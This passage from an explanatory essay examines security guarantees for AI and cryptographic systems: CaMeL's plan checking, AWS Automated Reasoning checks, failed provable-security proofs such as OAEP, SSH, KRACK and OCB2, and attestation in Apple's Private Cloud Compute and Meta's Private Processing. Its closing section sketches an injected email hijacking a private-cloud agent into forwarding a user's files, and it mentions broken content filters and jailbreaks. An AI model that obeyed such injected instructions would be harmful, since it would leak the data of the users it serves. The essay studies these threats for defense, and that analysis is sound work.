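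Google describes the second model that checks an agent's actions in Chrome as "inspired partially" by the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL. But that check depends on a model's judgement, so it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that CaMeL's interpreter does.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies a policy only when a tool is about to run. If a plan lacks a required approval, the agent may do an hour's work before the policy stops it at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to find such problems in advance. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every move between points. A model checker, software that examines all the possible paths, then tests the map against rules such as this one:

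Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approval(host, isolation))

The rule is that the agent may cut a computer off from the network only with the incident response team's approval. If a path through the plan breaks this rule, the model checker returns that path as a counterexample, which the planner can use to repair the plan. CaMeLoT assumes that any loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

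This proof is strong because it covers every path through the modelled plan, not just the tested ones. But users can write the rules in English and have an LLM translate them into logic. If the LLM mistranslates a rule, the model checker will prove the wrong thing without warning. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks have the same weakness.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offers Automated Reasoning checks as part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for companies that build on LLMs. Unlike CaMeL, the checks are meant to catch wrong answers, such as a chatbot telling an employee about a benefit the company doesn't offer.

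The customer supplies a document, such as a handbook, and the system turns its rules into formal logic. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the question and the answer into logic too. A solver, which is ordinary mathematical software, then looks for a case in which the translated rules and the facts in the question are true but the answer is false. If no such case exists, the solver has proved that the answer, as translated, follows from those rules and facts.

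Suppose a handbook grants parental leave after twelve months of continuous service. An employee who joined fourteen months ago, but spent three of those months working elsewhere, asks whether they qualify, and the chatbot says yes. If the translated rule is "months since joining > 12 ⇒ eligible", the solver will correctly prove that the employee is eligible under that rule. The translation dropped the word "continuous", and the solver has no way to detect the omission. A wrong answer can also pass the check when the rule is perfect, if the language model misreads the employee's question.

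AWS first promised that Automated Reasoning checks would provide proof, and later added an accuracy figure. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate and said that such tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". For the full launch in August 2025, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" along with "provable assurance". AWS's news blog called this "up to 99% verification accuracy". *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats "up to 99% accuracy" and says that the checks validate outputs "with mathematical rigor".

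A sound solver doesn't produce wrong proofs, so the errors implied by the 99% figure presumably come from the translation or the rules. If so, the percentage, which applies to the whole product, is a more honest claim than "provable", which applies only to the solver.

The percentage is still hard to use. Because it is stated as "up to", a customer who measured 80% would not have refuted it. The phrase "at detecting correct responses" is also ambiguous. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right and the check approves 891 of those, it has detected 99% of the right answers, even if it also approved all 100 wrong ones. But if the phrase means that 99% of approved answers are right, the check can have approved at most 9 wrong answers along with those 891. A company that wants to catch false answers needs the second kind of figure.

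Amazon acknowledges some limits. HKU SPACE's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), which appears to reproduce an AWS article, says automated reasoning can't "handle ambiguous situations", needs a "precise, formal definition of rules" and is unsuitable for decisions that need human judgement. Handbooks and customers' questions are rarely precise or formal, so this is close to admitting that the difficult part comes before the proof. AWS also says the feature helps detect ambiguity, which would let it flag some doubtful answers instead of approving them. Yet the same article promises "mathematical proof of policy adherence". HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, apparently another AWS article, goes further, describing AI decisions turned into "provably correct,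 auditable results".

CaMeL also depends on a language model's translation, because the privileged LLM turns the user's request into a program and may do so incorrectly. But it does this before any outside text arrives, so an attacker who controls only the meeting notes can't influence the translation. Amazon's language model, by contrast, translates the answer the customer wants to check. The check may be least reliable when the customer needs it most, because vague or oddly worded answers are both more likely to be wrong and harder to translate.

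AWS contrasts the solver with "traditional sampling-based testing methods". The contrast is justified for the solver, because a proof covers every case that the formula describes, but not for the product as a whole. HKU SPACE's *Build reliable AI systems with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock*, which also seems to come from AWS, advises customers to write test cases and annotate their policies to make them more accurate. Customers therefore rely on sampling-based testing to find out whether the rules mean what the handbook means.

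## Provable security in cryptography: earlier guarantees that failed

Cryptographers had to put ordinary requirements into formal terms long before Amazon did. In the early 1980s they began to define security mathematically and prove that their schemes met the definitions, an approach they call provable security. Several schemes with published proofs have still failed. Because the definitions and proofs were public, other people could find out which part was wrong in each case.

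### How a reduction works

A proof of this kind needs a definition of security, an assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, and an argument connecting the two.

*OAEP Reconsidered* (Shoup, 2001) sets out the usual definition of security for public-key encryption as a game. The attacker writes two messages of equal length and receives an encryption of one, chosen by coin toss. Both before and after this, the attacker may have any other ciphertext (encrypted message) decrypted. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

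The argument is called a reduction. It is a recipe for turning any successful attacker into a solver of the hard problem, so if the problem really is hard, no such attacker exists. One of the simplest reductions belongs to a scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by a public number *N* and sends the remainder. *N* is the product of two secret primes, and the assumption is that nobody can find them. Suppose someone had a machine that could undo the squaring. With *N* = 77, it would reveal the primes as follows:

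1. Pick a number, such as 10, and square it. Dividing 100 by 77 leaves 23.
2. Give the machine 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the machine can't tell which one was picked.
3. If it returns 32, subtract 10 to get 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the primes.

An answer of 45 also works, but 10 and 67 give no factor, so it takes two tries on average. Anyone who can break the scheme can therefore factor *N*.

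That proof is correct, but it covers only attackers who read ciphertexts. If an attacker can get the owner of the key to decrypt numbers of the attacker's choosing, the owner's answers can replace the machine's, and the same three steps used in the proof reveal the secret primes. The scheme is therefore insecure under a stronger definition that lets attackers request decryptions.

### What a loose proof guarantees

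A reduction may need far more work than the attacker it uses. Suppose that the hard problem costs 2^128 steps, and that the reduction turns an attack costing *T* steps into a solution costing 2^60 × *T*. The solution can't cost less than 2^128, so

*T* ≥ 2^128 / 2^60 = 2^68

A computing cluster that performs 10^15 steps a second would need about 10^16 years for 2^128 steps, but only three and a half days for 2^68. The proof doesn't rule out a three-day attack, though it doesn't show that one exists. To guarantee 2^128 steps, the designers would need a problem that takes 2^188 steps to solve, which usually means longer keys and slower software.

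Part of the loss often comes from the number of users. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, point out that the classic definitions cover one user, while a real attacker can target all users at once and need only one success. Extending a one-user proof to a billion users can weaken the guarantee by a factor of about 2^30. Shoup considered some published reductions too loose to guarantee anything meaningful for 1,024-bit RSA keys.

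The next four schemes failed for other reasons:

| Scheme | Proof | Fault published | What was wrong | What attackers could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAEP | 1994 | 2001 | A step in the argument was missing | Nothing known, when used with RSA |
| Modified SSH | 2002 | 2009 | The model left out how servers read messages | Small pieces of a message |
| WPA2 handshake | 2005 | 2017 | The proof did not cover installing the key | Wi-Fi traffic |
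| OCB2 | 2004 | 2018 | The proof used a component outside its safe conditions | Forged messages, then decrypted ones |

### The step missing from OAEP

RSA, the best-known public-key cipher, is unsafe when applied directly to a message, so software first mixes the message with random data. In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a method for this called OAEP, which became the industry standard. Cryptographers widely believed OAEP was secure in the game described above as long as the underlying cipher was hard to reverse.

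Shoup found that nobody had proved the claimed security of the OAEP encryption scheme. Bellare and Rogaway had correctly proved that it has a property called plaintext awareness, which means roughly that nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without knowing the message inside it. They then stated, without proof, that this property protects against attackers who can have ciphertexts decrypted. It does so only if attackers lose that ability when they receive the target ciphertext. An attacker who keeps it might alter the target into a valid encryption of a related message, have that decrypted, and work out the original message.

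The mistake was in how the OAEP reduction answered the attacker's decryption requests, which a reduction has to do without the key. It relied on a record of the inputs to the scheme's hash functions, which scramble data. But the record included the values used to create the target ciphertext, which the attacker doesn't have and the reduction wasn't entitled to use.

Shoup also proved that the usual kind of proof could not close the gap for OAEP in general. But OAEP with RSA turned out to be secure, "essentially by accident, rather than by design", because of RSA's particular algebra. Shoup sketched a proof for one version of RSA, and other cryptographers soon proved the remaining cases with a looser reduction.

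For about seven years, an industry standard relied on a proof that did not exist, though no known attack resulted from the mistake. Even the repaired proofs use the random oracle model, which treats hash functions as perfectly random, and no real function is.

### What the SSH model left out

Engineers use SSH to log in to remote computers. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, called its encryption insecure, proposed several small modifications and proved the modified versions secure.

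In the security model, a server receives a complete message, then either decrypts it or returns a single kind of error. Real SSH servers can't work this way because each message starts with its own length, in encrypted form. The server has to decrypt the length to know how much data to wait for, before it can check that the message is genuine. How long it waits and how it fails therefore depend on secret data.

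In *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), Albrecht, Paterson and Watson used this to recover parts of messages from OpenSSH, which more than 80% of SSH servers ran at the time. Each attempt had one chance in 262,144 of revealing 32 bits, or four characters, and a variant had one chance in 16,384 of revealing 14 bits. Each failure ended the connection. Against an unmodified server, the 14-bit attack succeeded several times but the 32-bit attack never did, so the immediate risk was low.

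OpenSSH ran the original SSH protocol, which Bellare and colleagues had never called secure. They had proved modified versions secure, but Albrecht and colleagues showed that one of these would have been at least as vulnerable to their attack if programmers had added it to OpenSSH in the obvious way. An administrator who had switched to that version could have gained no protection. Three other modified versions resisted the attack.

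The following year, in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) built a model that reflected how OpenSSH behaves and proved that one of the three surviving versions was secure in it. But *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* reports that a scan from late 2015 or early 2016 found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the 2009 attack.

TLS, which protects web traffic, was also attacked twice in ways its security proofs did not cover. Koblitz and Menezes recount that a 2001 proof left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a fixed length, and that an attack published in 2003 exploited it. Engineers then changed the protocol but left a timing difference that they thought was too small to matter. A 2011 proof assumed that attackers could not tell one decryption error from another, but in 2013 researchers used the timing difference to tell them apart. The 2018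 version of TLS dropped that way of encrypting.

### WPA2 and the gap between two proofs

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved this handshake correct, including that attackers can't learn the key. Other cryptographers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as it never uses the same packet number twice with the same key.

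That condition matters because the encryption turns the key and the packet number into a stream of random-looking bits, *s*, and combines it with the message. If two messages *a* and *b* share a stream, an eavesdropper can cancel it out. With ⊕ for bit-by-bit addition:

(*a* ⊕ *s*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *s*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

Anyone who knows one of the messages can then read the other.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack in which someone within range makes a device reinstall a key it is already using. This resets the packet numbers to zero, so they repeat and the attacker can decrypt traffic. Android 6 devices installed an all-zero key instead.

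None of this contradicted the 2005 theorem. The handshake still produced a secret key, but the theorem did not cover when or how often a device installs it. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), Matthew Green concluded that people had examined the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently never the connection between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues' three agents, each protected by CaMeL, failed in much the same way.

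Green mostly blamed IEEE, which wrote the standard, for working behind closed doors, restricting access to its documents and never describing the handshake formally. Green also thought that analysing the handshake and the encryption together was close to the limit of what people can reason about. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a combined proof would have been easy and would have exposed the flaw if IEEE had required one. The commenter has a point, because the encryption proof openly stated that packet numbers must not repeat, and someone only needed to ask which part of the system ensured this.

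### OCB2, a broken international standard

OCB2 encrypts messages and lets the recipient detect forgeries. It was published in 2004 with a security proof and became part of an ISO standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that an attacker could forge a message after obtaining a single encryption of mostly known text. These attacks did not break the privacy of messages, but by mid-November *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (Iwata, 2018) had extended them, also building on work by Bertram Poettering, to recover the messages.

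The four researchers then explained the fault together in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019). OCB2 contains a component that is secure only under certain technical restrictions, which OCB2 does not always respect. The designers introduced the flaw when they altered the previous version, OCB1, partly to make it faster. The proof for OCB2 relied on a true theorem about the component but applied it to cases it did not cover.

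Bernstein (2018), a cryptographer, called the story "terrifying". The scheme was fairly well known, and its proof had been public for fourteen years. *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* later reported a small flaw in the proof of the scheme's successor, OCB3, which had seemed safe to Bernstein. This flaw was again caused by an unstated condition. It affects only systems that use short nonces (the numbers that must differ for every message), but in those systems it can destroy both secrecy and authenticity until the key changes.

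### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began criticising the field before most of these failures came to light. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is "of limited relevance" to cryptography and often misleads. In their 2019 overview, they call "provable security" an oxymoron and prefer the word "argument". They say outsiders expect a proof to be certain and too technical to question, so a proof can discourage people from examining a scheme further.

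In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a "rigorous proof of security" for one of the ways two Bluetooth devices agree on a key. The proof assumed that the final check covered everything the devices had sent each other, but the real protocol checked only one coordinate of each elliptic-curve point they exchanged. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann altered the unchecked coordinate and learned the devices' key a quarter of the time.

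Koblitz and Menezes also object to basing a proof on the assumed hardness of a problem invented for a single scheme. Few mathematicians study such a problem, so nobody learns whether it is hard. A researcher who solves one may get little credit, because the designers can answer that their scheme remains unbroken and publish a new proof from a slightly different assumption. Koblitz and Menezes list several such assumptions that failed, including one case where keys that should have taken about 2^80 steps to recover took 5 minutes for one choice of parameters and 30 minutes for another.

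In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Goldreich called Koblitz and Menezes's 2004 claims "utterly wrong". His main argument was that an attacker acts after the designer has finished and looks for situations the designer did not foresee, which are the situations where the designer's intuition is least reliable. He concluded that only a precise definition with a rigorous argument can cover attacks that nobody has imagined.

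In Goldreich's view, the choice of what to prove changed cryptography. If encryption is defined as secure when nobody can find the key, a scheme that sends the message unencrypted, without using the key, meets the definition. If the definition is that nobody can recover the whole message, a scheme that encrypts only the second half meets it. Goldreich says that people proposed definitions like these and proved that schemes met them. When the schemes failed, critics blamed the proofs, although the definitions were at fault.

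In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, Lipton (2010) recounts a 1976 presentation by the computer scientist Gerry Popek about a project to prove an operating system secure. Popek expected the work to take two more years. He wrote a formula on the board that was meant to state that the system leaked no data. Lipton proved it on the spot, because it was true of every possible system. Popek replied that the team would have to find another formula.

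Goldreich is right to defend security proofs as a method. Koblitz and Menezes offer no better way to deal with unforeseen attacks, and they accept that proofs encourage precision and exclude whole classes of attack. Goldreich also warned against assuming that a scheme stays secure after a small change, and the change from OCB1 to OCB2 illustrates the danger.

But Koblitz and Menezes are right about how people use proofs. OCB2's designers supplied a new proof for the changed scheme, and it was wrong. Goldreich is right that mistakes are a normal part of science, but that doesn't help a company that has built a product on a faulty proof. Lipton adds that many cryptographic proofs have few readers, since other researchers don't teach them or build on them, so errors can survive for a long time.

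Cryptographers disagree about whether to use the random oracle model in practice. Koblitz and Menezes think it has a better record than some other simplifications. Goldreich would abolish it because people mistake a sanity check for evidence of security. Shoup takes a middle position and considers it good engineering when every scheme with a stronger proof is too slow to use. Most working engineers would probably agree with him.

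### Bugs in verified systems

Green proposes having computers check the proofs, preferably against the source code that people run. Careful formal checking would probably have exposed the mistakes in the OAEP and OCB2 proofs, where a step did not follow. It would not have helped with SSH, because that proof was about the wrong model, and a computer can verify such a proof without detecting that the model is wrong.

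In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate work across several computers and whose developers had written machine-checked proofs of their correctness. Through testing and code review, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give clients wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on assumptions about things like the network and the file system. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

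The researchers looked for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. The proofs held for the parts they covered, as they did for the compiler CompCert. Knowing where that coverage ended also made testing easier. The researchers built a tool that focuses on those boundaries and could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs found elsewhere.

### HAWK and the limits of expert review

A security proof cannot establish its own hardness assumption. Cryptographers believe factoring is hard because skilled people have tried for decades to find a fast method and failed. Every reduction therefore depends on something like the effort claims that Anthropic makes about jailbreaks. Reviewing a new scheme produces the same kind of evidence, but over a much shorter period.

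HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

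Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts the work by far more than half. If a key's strength falls from 128 bits to 64, the attack takes 2^64 steps. That is the square root of the original 2^128, and less than the loose proof above could guarantee.

The selection process still did much of what it should, since nobody had deployed HAWK and its failure exposed no users. OCB2 had been an international standard for nine years when it was broken. But HAWK's reviewers had missed a weakness that a model helped to find in less than three days. Years of review without a break are now weaker evidence that other schemes are secure, unless the reviewers had tools like those an attacker would use.

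### What explicit definitions made possible

Some of cryptography's important definitions came from failures. In 1979 Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman published a way for two people to play poker over a communication line without a trusted dealer. Lipton noticed that their encryption preserved one mathematical property of each card, so the dealer could control who got the aces. Rivest's repair stopped that, but the other player could still learn a few bits of information about the dealer's hand. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali later told Lipton how much this problem had influenced them. They developed a definition under which an encrypted message must not reveal even partial information, and the game with two messages is based on that definition.

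Once a definition of security is public, researchers can look for flaws in it as well as in the scheme. Koblitz and Menezes point out that the standard definition of a secure signature, which dates from 1984, does not rule out someone creating a second key under which another person's signature also appears valid. This hardly mattered when digital signatures only replaced handwritten ones, but in an online lottery it could let a cheat claim the winner's ticket. In 2015 researchers found the same weakness in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for any site, but the developers fixed the protocol before using it.

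Testers can also use a proof to decide where to look. Koblitz and Menezes note that attackers benefit too, since they can skip the attacks that a theorem excludes. The developers of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke had no precise definition of the text a filter should stop, so they could not tell testers which attacks were excluded. CaMeL's guarantee depends on stated assumptions about the user's request, the labels and the policies, so its developers could direct testers to those assumptions.

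The definition made the SSH repair possible. Albrecht and colleagues could list what the 2002 model had left out: the encrypted length, the different errors and messages arriving in pieces. Paterson and Watson corrected the published model in about a year.

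## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: a privacy claim outsiders can inspect

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's server system for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to process itself. Apple announced it in June 2024 with a privacy promise, and specified what the promise meant and which attackers it considered, as cryptographers do when they publish a security definition. Outsiders can check which software the servers run and look for ways the promise fails.

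### The promise

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* states three guarantees. The servers use a person's data only to fulfil that person's request. They delete the data after returning the answer and keep none of it in logs. The data is "never available to Apple", even to staff with administrative access to the servers.

These claims are absolute. An ordinary policy that says "we do not store your data" is absolute too, but outsiders have almost no way to find a counterexample to it. Apple gives the example of an update that adds routine logging and accidentally records sensitive data. Researchers could not detect the change, and the company might not notice it either. Engineers who repair a failing server can usually read the data on it too. Customers of such a service have to trust the company's competence as well as its honesty.

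Messaging apps can avoid this problem with end-to-end encryption because their servers only pass messages along, but an LLM server has to process the text. Homomorphic encryption would let it compute on encrypted data, but *PCC* (2024), an assessment of Apple's design by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that this method doesn't yet scale to LLMs. PCC servers therefore decrypt each request, and users' privacy depends on what the servers do next. Trail of Bits still called the design "exceptional".

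### How an iPhone checks a server

The check has four parts:

1. The server's hardware measures its software by computing a cryptographic fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the code, and signs the result. Engineers call this signed evidence an attestation.
2. Apple enters the fingerprints of each software release in a public log. It can add entries but can't remove one without detection.
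3. The phone compares the attestation with the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with matching software can read it.
4. Researchers download the software behind each log entry, confirm that the fingerprint matches, and look for ways in which the software could keep or leak data.

A valid signature shows that the measurement came from a chip whose key Apple has certified. Apple designs the chip and issues the certificate, so users still have to trust that the chip measures correctly and that nobody can extract the key. Apple takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Apple (2026) also published an Ernst & Young report on its controls for setting up PCC servers, covering May 2025 to April 2026. The report is useful because researchers can't examine that stage on their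 own computers, but it is evidence about Apple's procedures, not about any particular chip.

The log prevents Apple, or someone who has stolen its signing keys, from secretly running different software for one user, because phones reject software that isn't in the log. But a log entry doesn't mean that a release is safe. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a harmful release could handle requests for weeks before researchers saw it. They would then have lasting evidence against Apple, which is a strong deterrent, but users would already have sent their data.

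Apple also wrote the phone software that refuses servers that fail its check. It has published the source code for this software, so researchers can confirm that the check works as described. Users still depend on Apple not to release an update that skips the check.

Apple publishes every program on the servers as machine code, but it releases the source code that programmers write and read only for "certain key components" and under a limited licence. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists among these components the code that creates and checks attestations and the filter that controls which log records may leave a server. For the rest, researchers have to work from machine code, which is much slower.

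flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that outsiders cannot rebuild the programs from source and get identical files, so they can't confirm that the published source is what the servers run. That is a real gap, but a smaller one than it sounds. The machine code that researchers download does have to match the servers' measurements, so a determined researcher can examine the real programs.

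Apple's threat model includes a skilled attacker with physical access to a server. To limit the damage, an outside company relays each request and hides the user's internet address. The phone encrypts the request so that only a small group of servers can read it, and Apple's system picks that group without knowing who the user is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 out of 10,000 servers can read each request and the choice is random. Someone who took over one server could read about 0.5% of requests but couldn't choose whose. A person who sent 200 requests would still have a 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, chance of sending at least one that the attacker could read. The design therefore protects a chosen victim, such as a politician, better than it protects users in general.

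### A flaw found with Apple's own tools

On October 24, 2024, Apple released a research environment that runs PCC's software on an ordinary Mac (MacRumors, *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities*, 2024). Apple also offered bounties of up to $50,000 for accidental disclosure of data and up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's code without restrictions.

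Drinor, a researcher at the security company Sentry, used this environment to find a flaw in the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, because the program mishandled file locations, an attacker could write files with full administrator rights and redirect the server's records of its AI activity to an outside machine. The published source code contained a function for a check that could have prevented the attack, but the function was empty.

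Apple paid $150,000, the maximum it had advertised for exposing user information from a privileged position on the network. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), names the same kind of attacker. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists a severity score of only 6.5 (medium) and doesn't include the flaw among those that attackers are known to have exploited. The demonstration took place in the research environment, so it exposed no real user's data.

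Users could not have detected this flaw by checking that the measurement matched, because the faulty program was part of the genuine software. MITRE lists every release before the repaired one as affected, so the flaw may have been there since launch, through more than a year of public inspection. Still, outsiders can check this fix more easily than the one for EchoLeak, where Copilot's customers had only Microsoft's word that the fix was in place. The record for PCC gives the number of the repaired release, which researchers can download and test.

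### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, which also prevents Meta's AI models from summarising them. Meta built Private Processing for users who choose to have AI features. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that no other system can access the data, "including Meta, WhatsApp or any third party". It also requires that any attempt to weaken this protection either make the system shut down or be publicly discoverable.

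The system runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs) on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips. A TEE is isolated by hardware, so even an operator who controls the rest of the machine's software should not be able to read what is inside. As with PCC, the user's app checks an attestation before sending anything. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), from an audit that Meta commissioned, explains that the internet company Cloudflare maintains the public log and that another company, Fastly, hides users' addresses from Meta. Having an outside company maintain the log makes it harder for Meta to tamper with.

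NCC Group spent 115 person-days auditing WhatsApp's Private Processing. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that the firm found strong privacy protection overall but warned about the system's critical dependencies. Trail of Bits also audited the system. heise's *Writing Help* counts 49 findings in the two reports, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates eight of its findings as high severity, four as medium, four as low and twelve as informational.

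Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four of these flaws in detail:

- The servers loaded some settings after taking the measurement, so a malicious Meta employee could have made them run extra code.
- The measurement left out data describing the server's hardware. False data could have given an attacker access to protected memory.
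- The app trusted the firmware's own report of which security fixes it had, so compromised firmware could have passed as up to date.
- An attestation contained no evidence that it was recent. An attacker who broke into one server could have reused its attestation indefinitely to impersonate Meta's service.

In each case, users' apps would have accepted the attestation as valid. The system therefore failed Meta's requirement that tampering either shut it down or be discoverable. Without the audits, Meta would probably have launched the system with the same promise and with flaws that made the promise false.

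Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unfixed and published its reasons. It also automated its software builds and began publishing a list of authorised servers in an outside log. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws came from how Meta had built the system, not from the idea of a TEE, though it expects other companies to make the same mistakes. It also reported that outsiders still had difficulty fully reproducing the server software, and flyingpenguin made much the same complaint about Apple.

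### TEE.fail

All of these flaws were in software. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the hardware that many such systems use for attestation (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They extracted secret attestation keys from Intel server processors that had a fully trusted, up-to-date status. Anyone with these keys can sign a false statement that a machine is running protected software. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running an AI workload without any TEE protection, and extracted a secret key from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

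The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in an earlier estimate for this type of attack. An attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which the company running the server has but a stranger on the internet usually doesn't.

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) still treats physical attacks of this kind as "out of scope". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that an update can't repair the underlying weakness in current processors.

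Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejected the chipmakers' answer because physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". A reader, Rob Stubbs, replied that the main benefits of TEEs are protection from malicious software on the same machine and evidence of which code is running. Both describe real uses. Intel and AMD are entitled to limit what they promise about a chip, but a company that says even its own staff can't read the data is making a promise about people who can open the server. If the chipmaker excludes those people from its threat model, the company has to supply the missing protection itself.

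Chuang and colleagues found this gap in several blockchain services, which used TEEs so that customers wouldn't have to trust whoever ran the machines. They recommend accepting attestations only from processors in places known to be physically secure. Trail of Bits reports that Meta similarly needed extra controls over which processors its system could trust, because AMD's threat model doesn't fully cover physical attacks.

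### Apple moves some requests to Google's servers

TEE.fail did not test Apple's chips, so it had no direct bearing on PCC when it appeared in 2025. That changed in June 2026, when Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud for its most demanding AI tasks. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as Intel processors with TDX (Intel's TEE technology), Nvidia graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Google Cloud also says the data's isolation relies on Intel TDX and Nvidia's technology. TEE.fail had defeated the attestation of both. As flyingpenguin points out, these servers lack Apple's Secure Enclave, the security chip at the centre of the original design.

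| System | Attestation hardware | Affected by TEE.fail | Extra protection against physical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple's servers | Apple chips | Not tested | Sealed servers, inspections, requests that attackers can't steer to a chosen server |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Intel, Nvidia and Google chips | Intel and Nvidia technology | A public record of approved hardware, attestation from at least two independent makers |
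| Meta's Private Processing | AMD and Nvidia chips | AMD and Nvidia technology | Restrictions on which processors to trust |

Apple's additions address much of the problem. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in PCC, so a key stolen from a machine outside PCC should be useless. For components that could leak user data, attestation must also rely on at least two independent manufacturers, so forging Intel's signature alone should not be enough. But TEE.fail also describes extracting secrets directly from protected programs, without forging an attestation. Someone with physical access to a listed server might be able to do the same. Users' protection would then depend on security in Google's data centres and on Apple's system for preventing attackers from choosing whose requests they receive.

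Apple says that its core requirements "remain exactly the same" on Google Cloud, but in the same announcement it says that the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. It did not say which protections were missing at first, so users whose requests went to Google that summer could not tell from the announcement which ones applied. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple's own servers were still running in parallel and that Apple had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it was using. The Ernst & Young report does not cover the preview because its period ended in April.

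Apple promised to publish the software for the Google servers, give researchers access to live servers through its bounty programme, and update its security guide later in 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, has a copy of a revised table of contents for the guide, and none of the new chapter titles mentions Google Cloud. As of December 2026, outsiders have much more published evidence about the servers Apple built than about the ones it uses at Google.

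The revised list also includes an agent that holds conversations and uses tools "with bounded cross-request state", meaning some information carries over from one request to the next. In 2024 Apple promised to retain nothing "in any form after the response is returned". These statements are compatible if Apple counts a whole conversation as one request, but an ordinary reader of the promise would not expect that. Researchers can at least check how long the information lasts, because the software that stores it has to appear in the log.

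### A private server can still run a hijacked model

Attestation identifies the software on the server, but it doesn't measure how well a model resists prompt injection or jailbreaks. An LLM can follow instructions injected by an attacker while the server runs exactly the software Apple published. Apple offers bounties for attacks that use a request to break into PCC, but an attacker can hijack an agent without breaking into the server.

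Suppose an injected email makes a PCC agent forward a user's private files to an outsider. The phone's checks would all pass, the server may still delete everything afterwards, and Apple's staff may never see any of it. But the leak would violate Apple's 2024 requirement, as ordinarily read, that data "must never be available to anyone other than the user", and the log and signatures don't cover this kind of leak. A jailbreak would pass the same checks, since a model can give a forbidden answer on a server that keeps the conversation private. To prevent either, Apple would need defences like those that Microsoft, Anthropic and CaMeL's developers have tried, and separate tests of whether they work.

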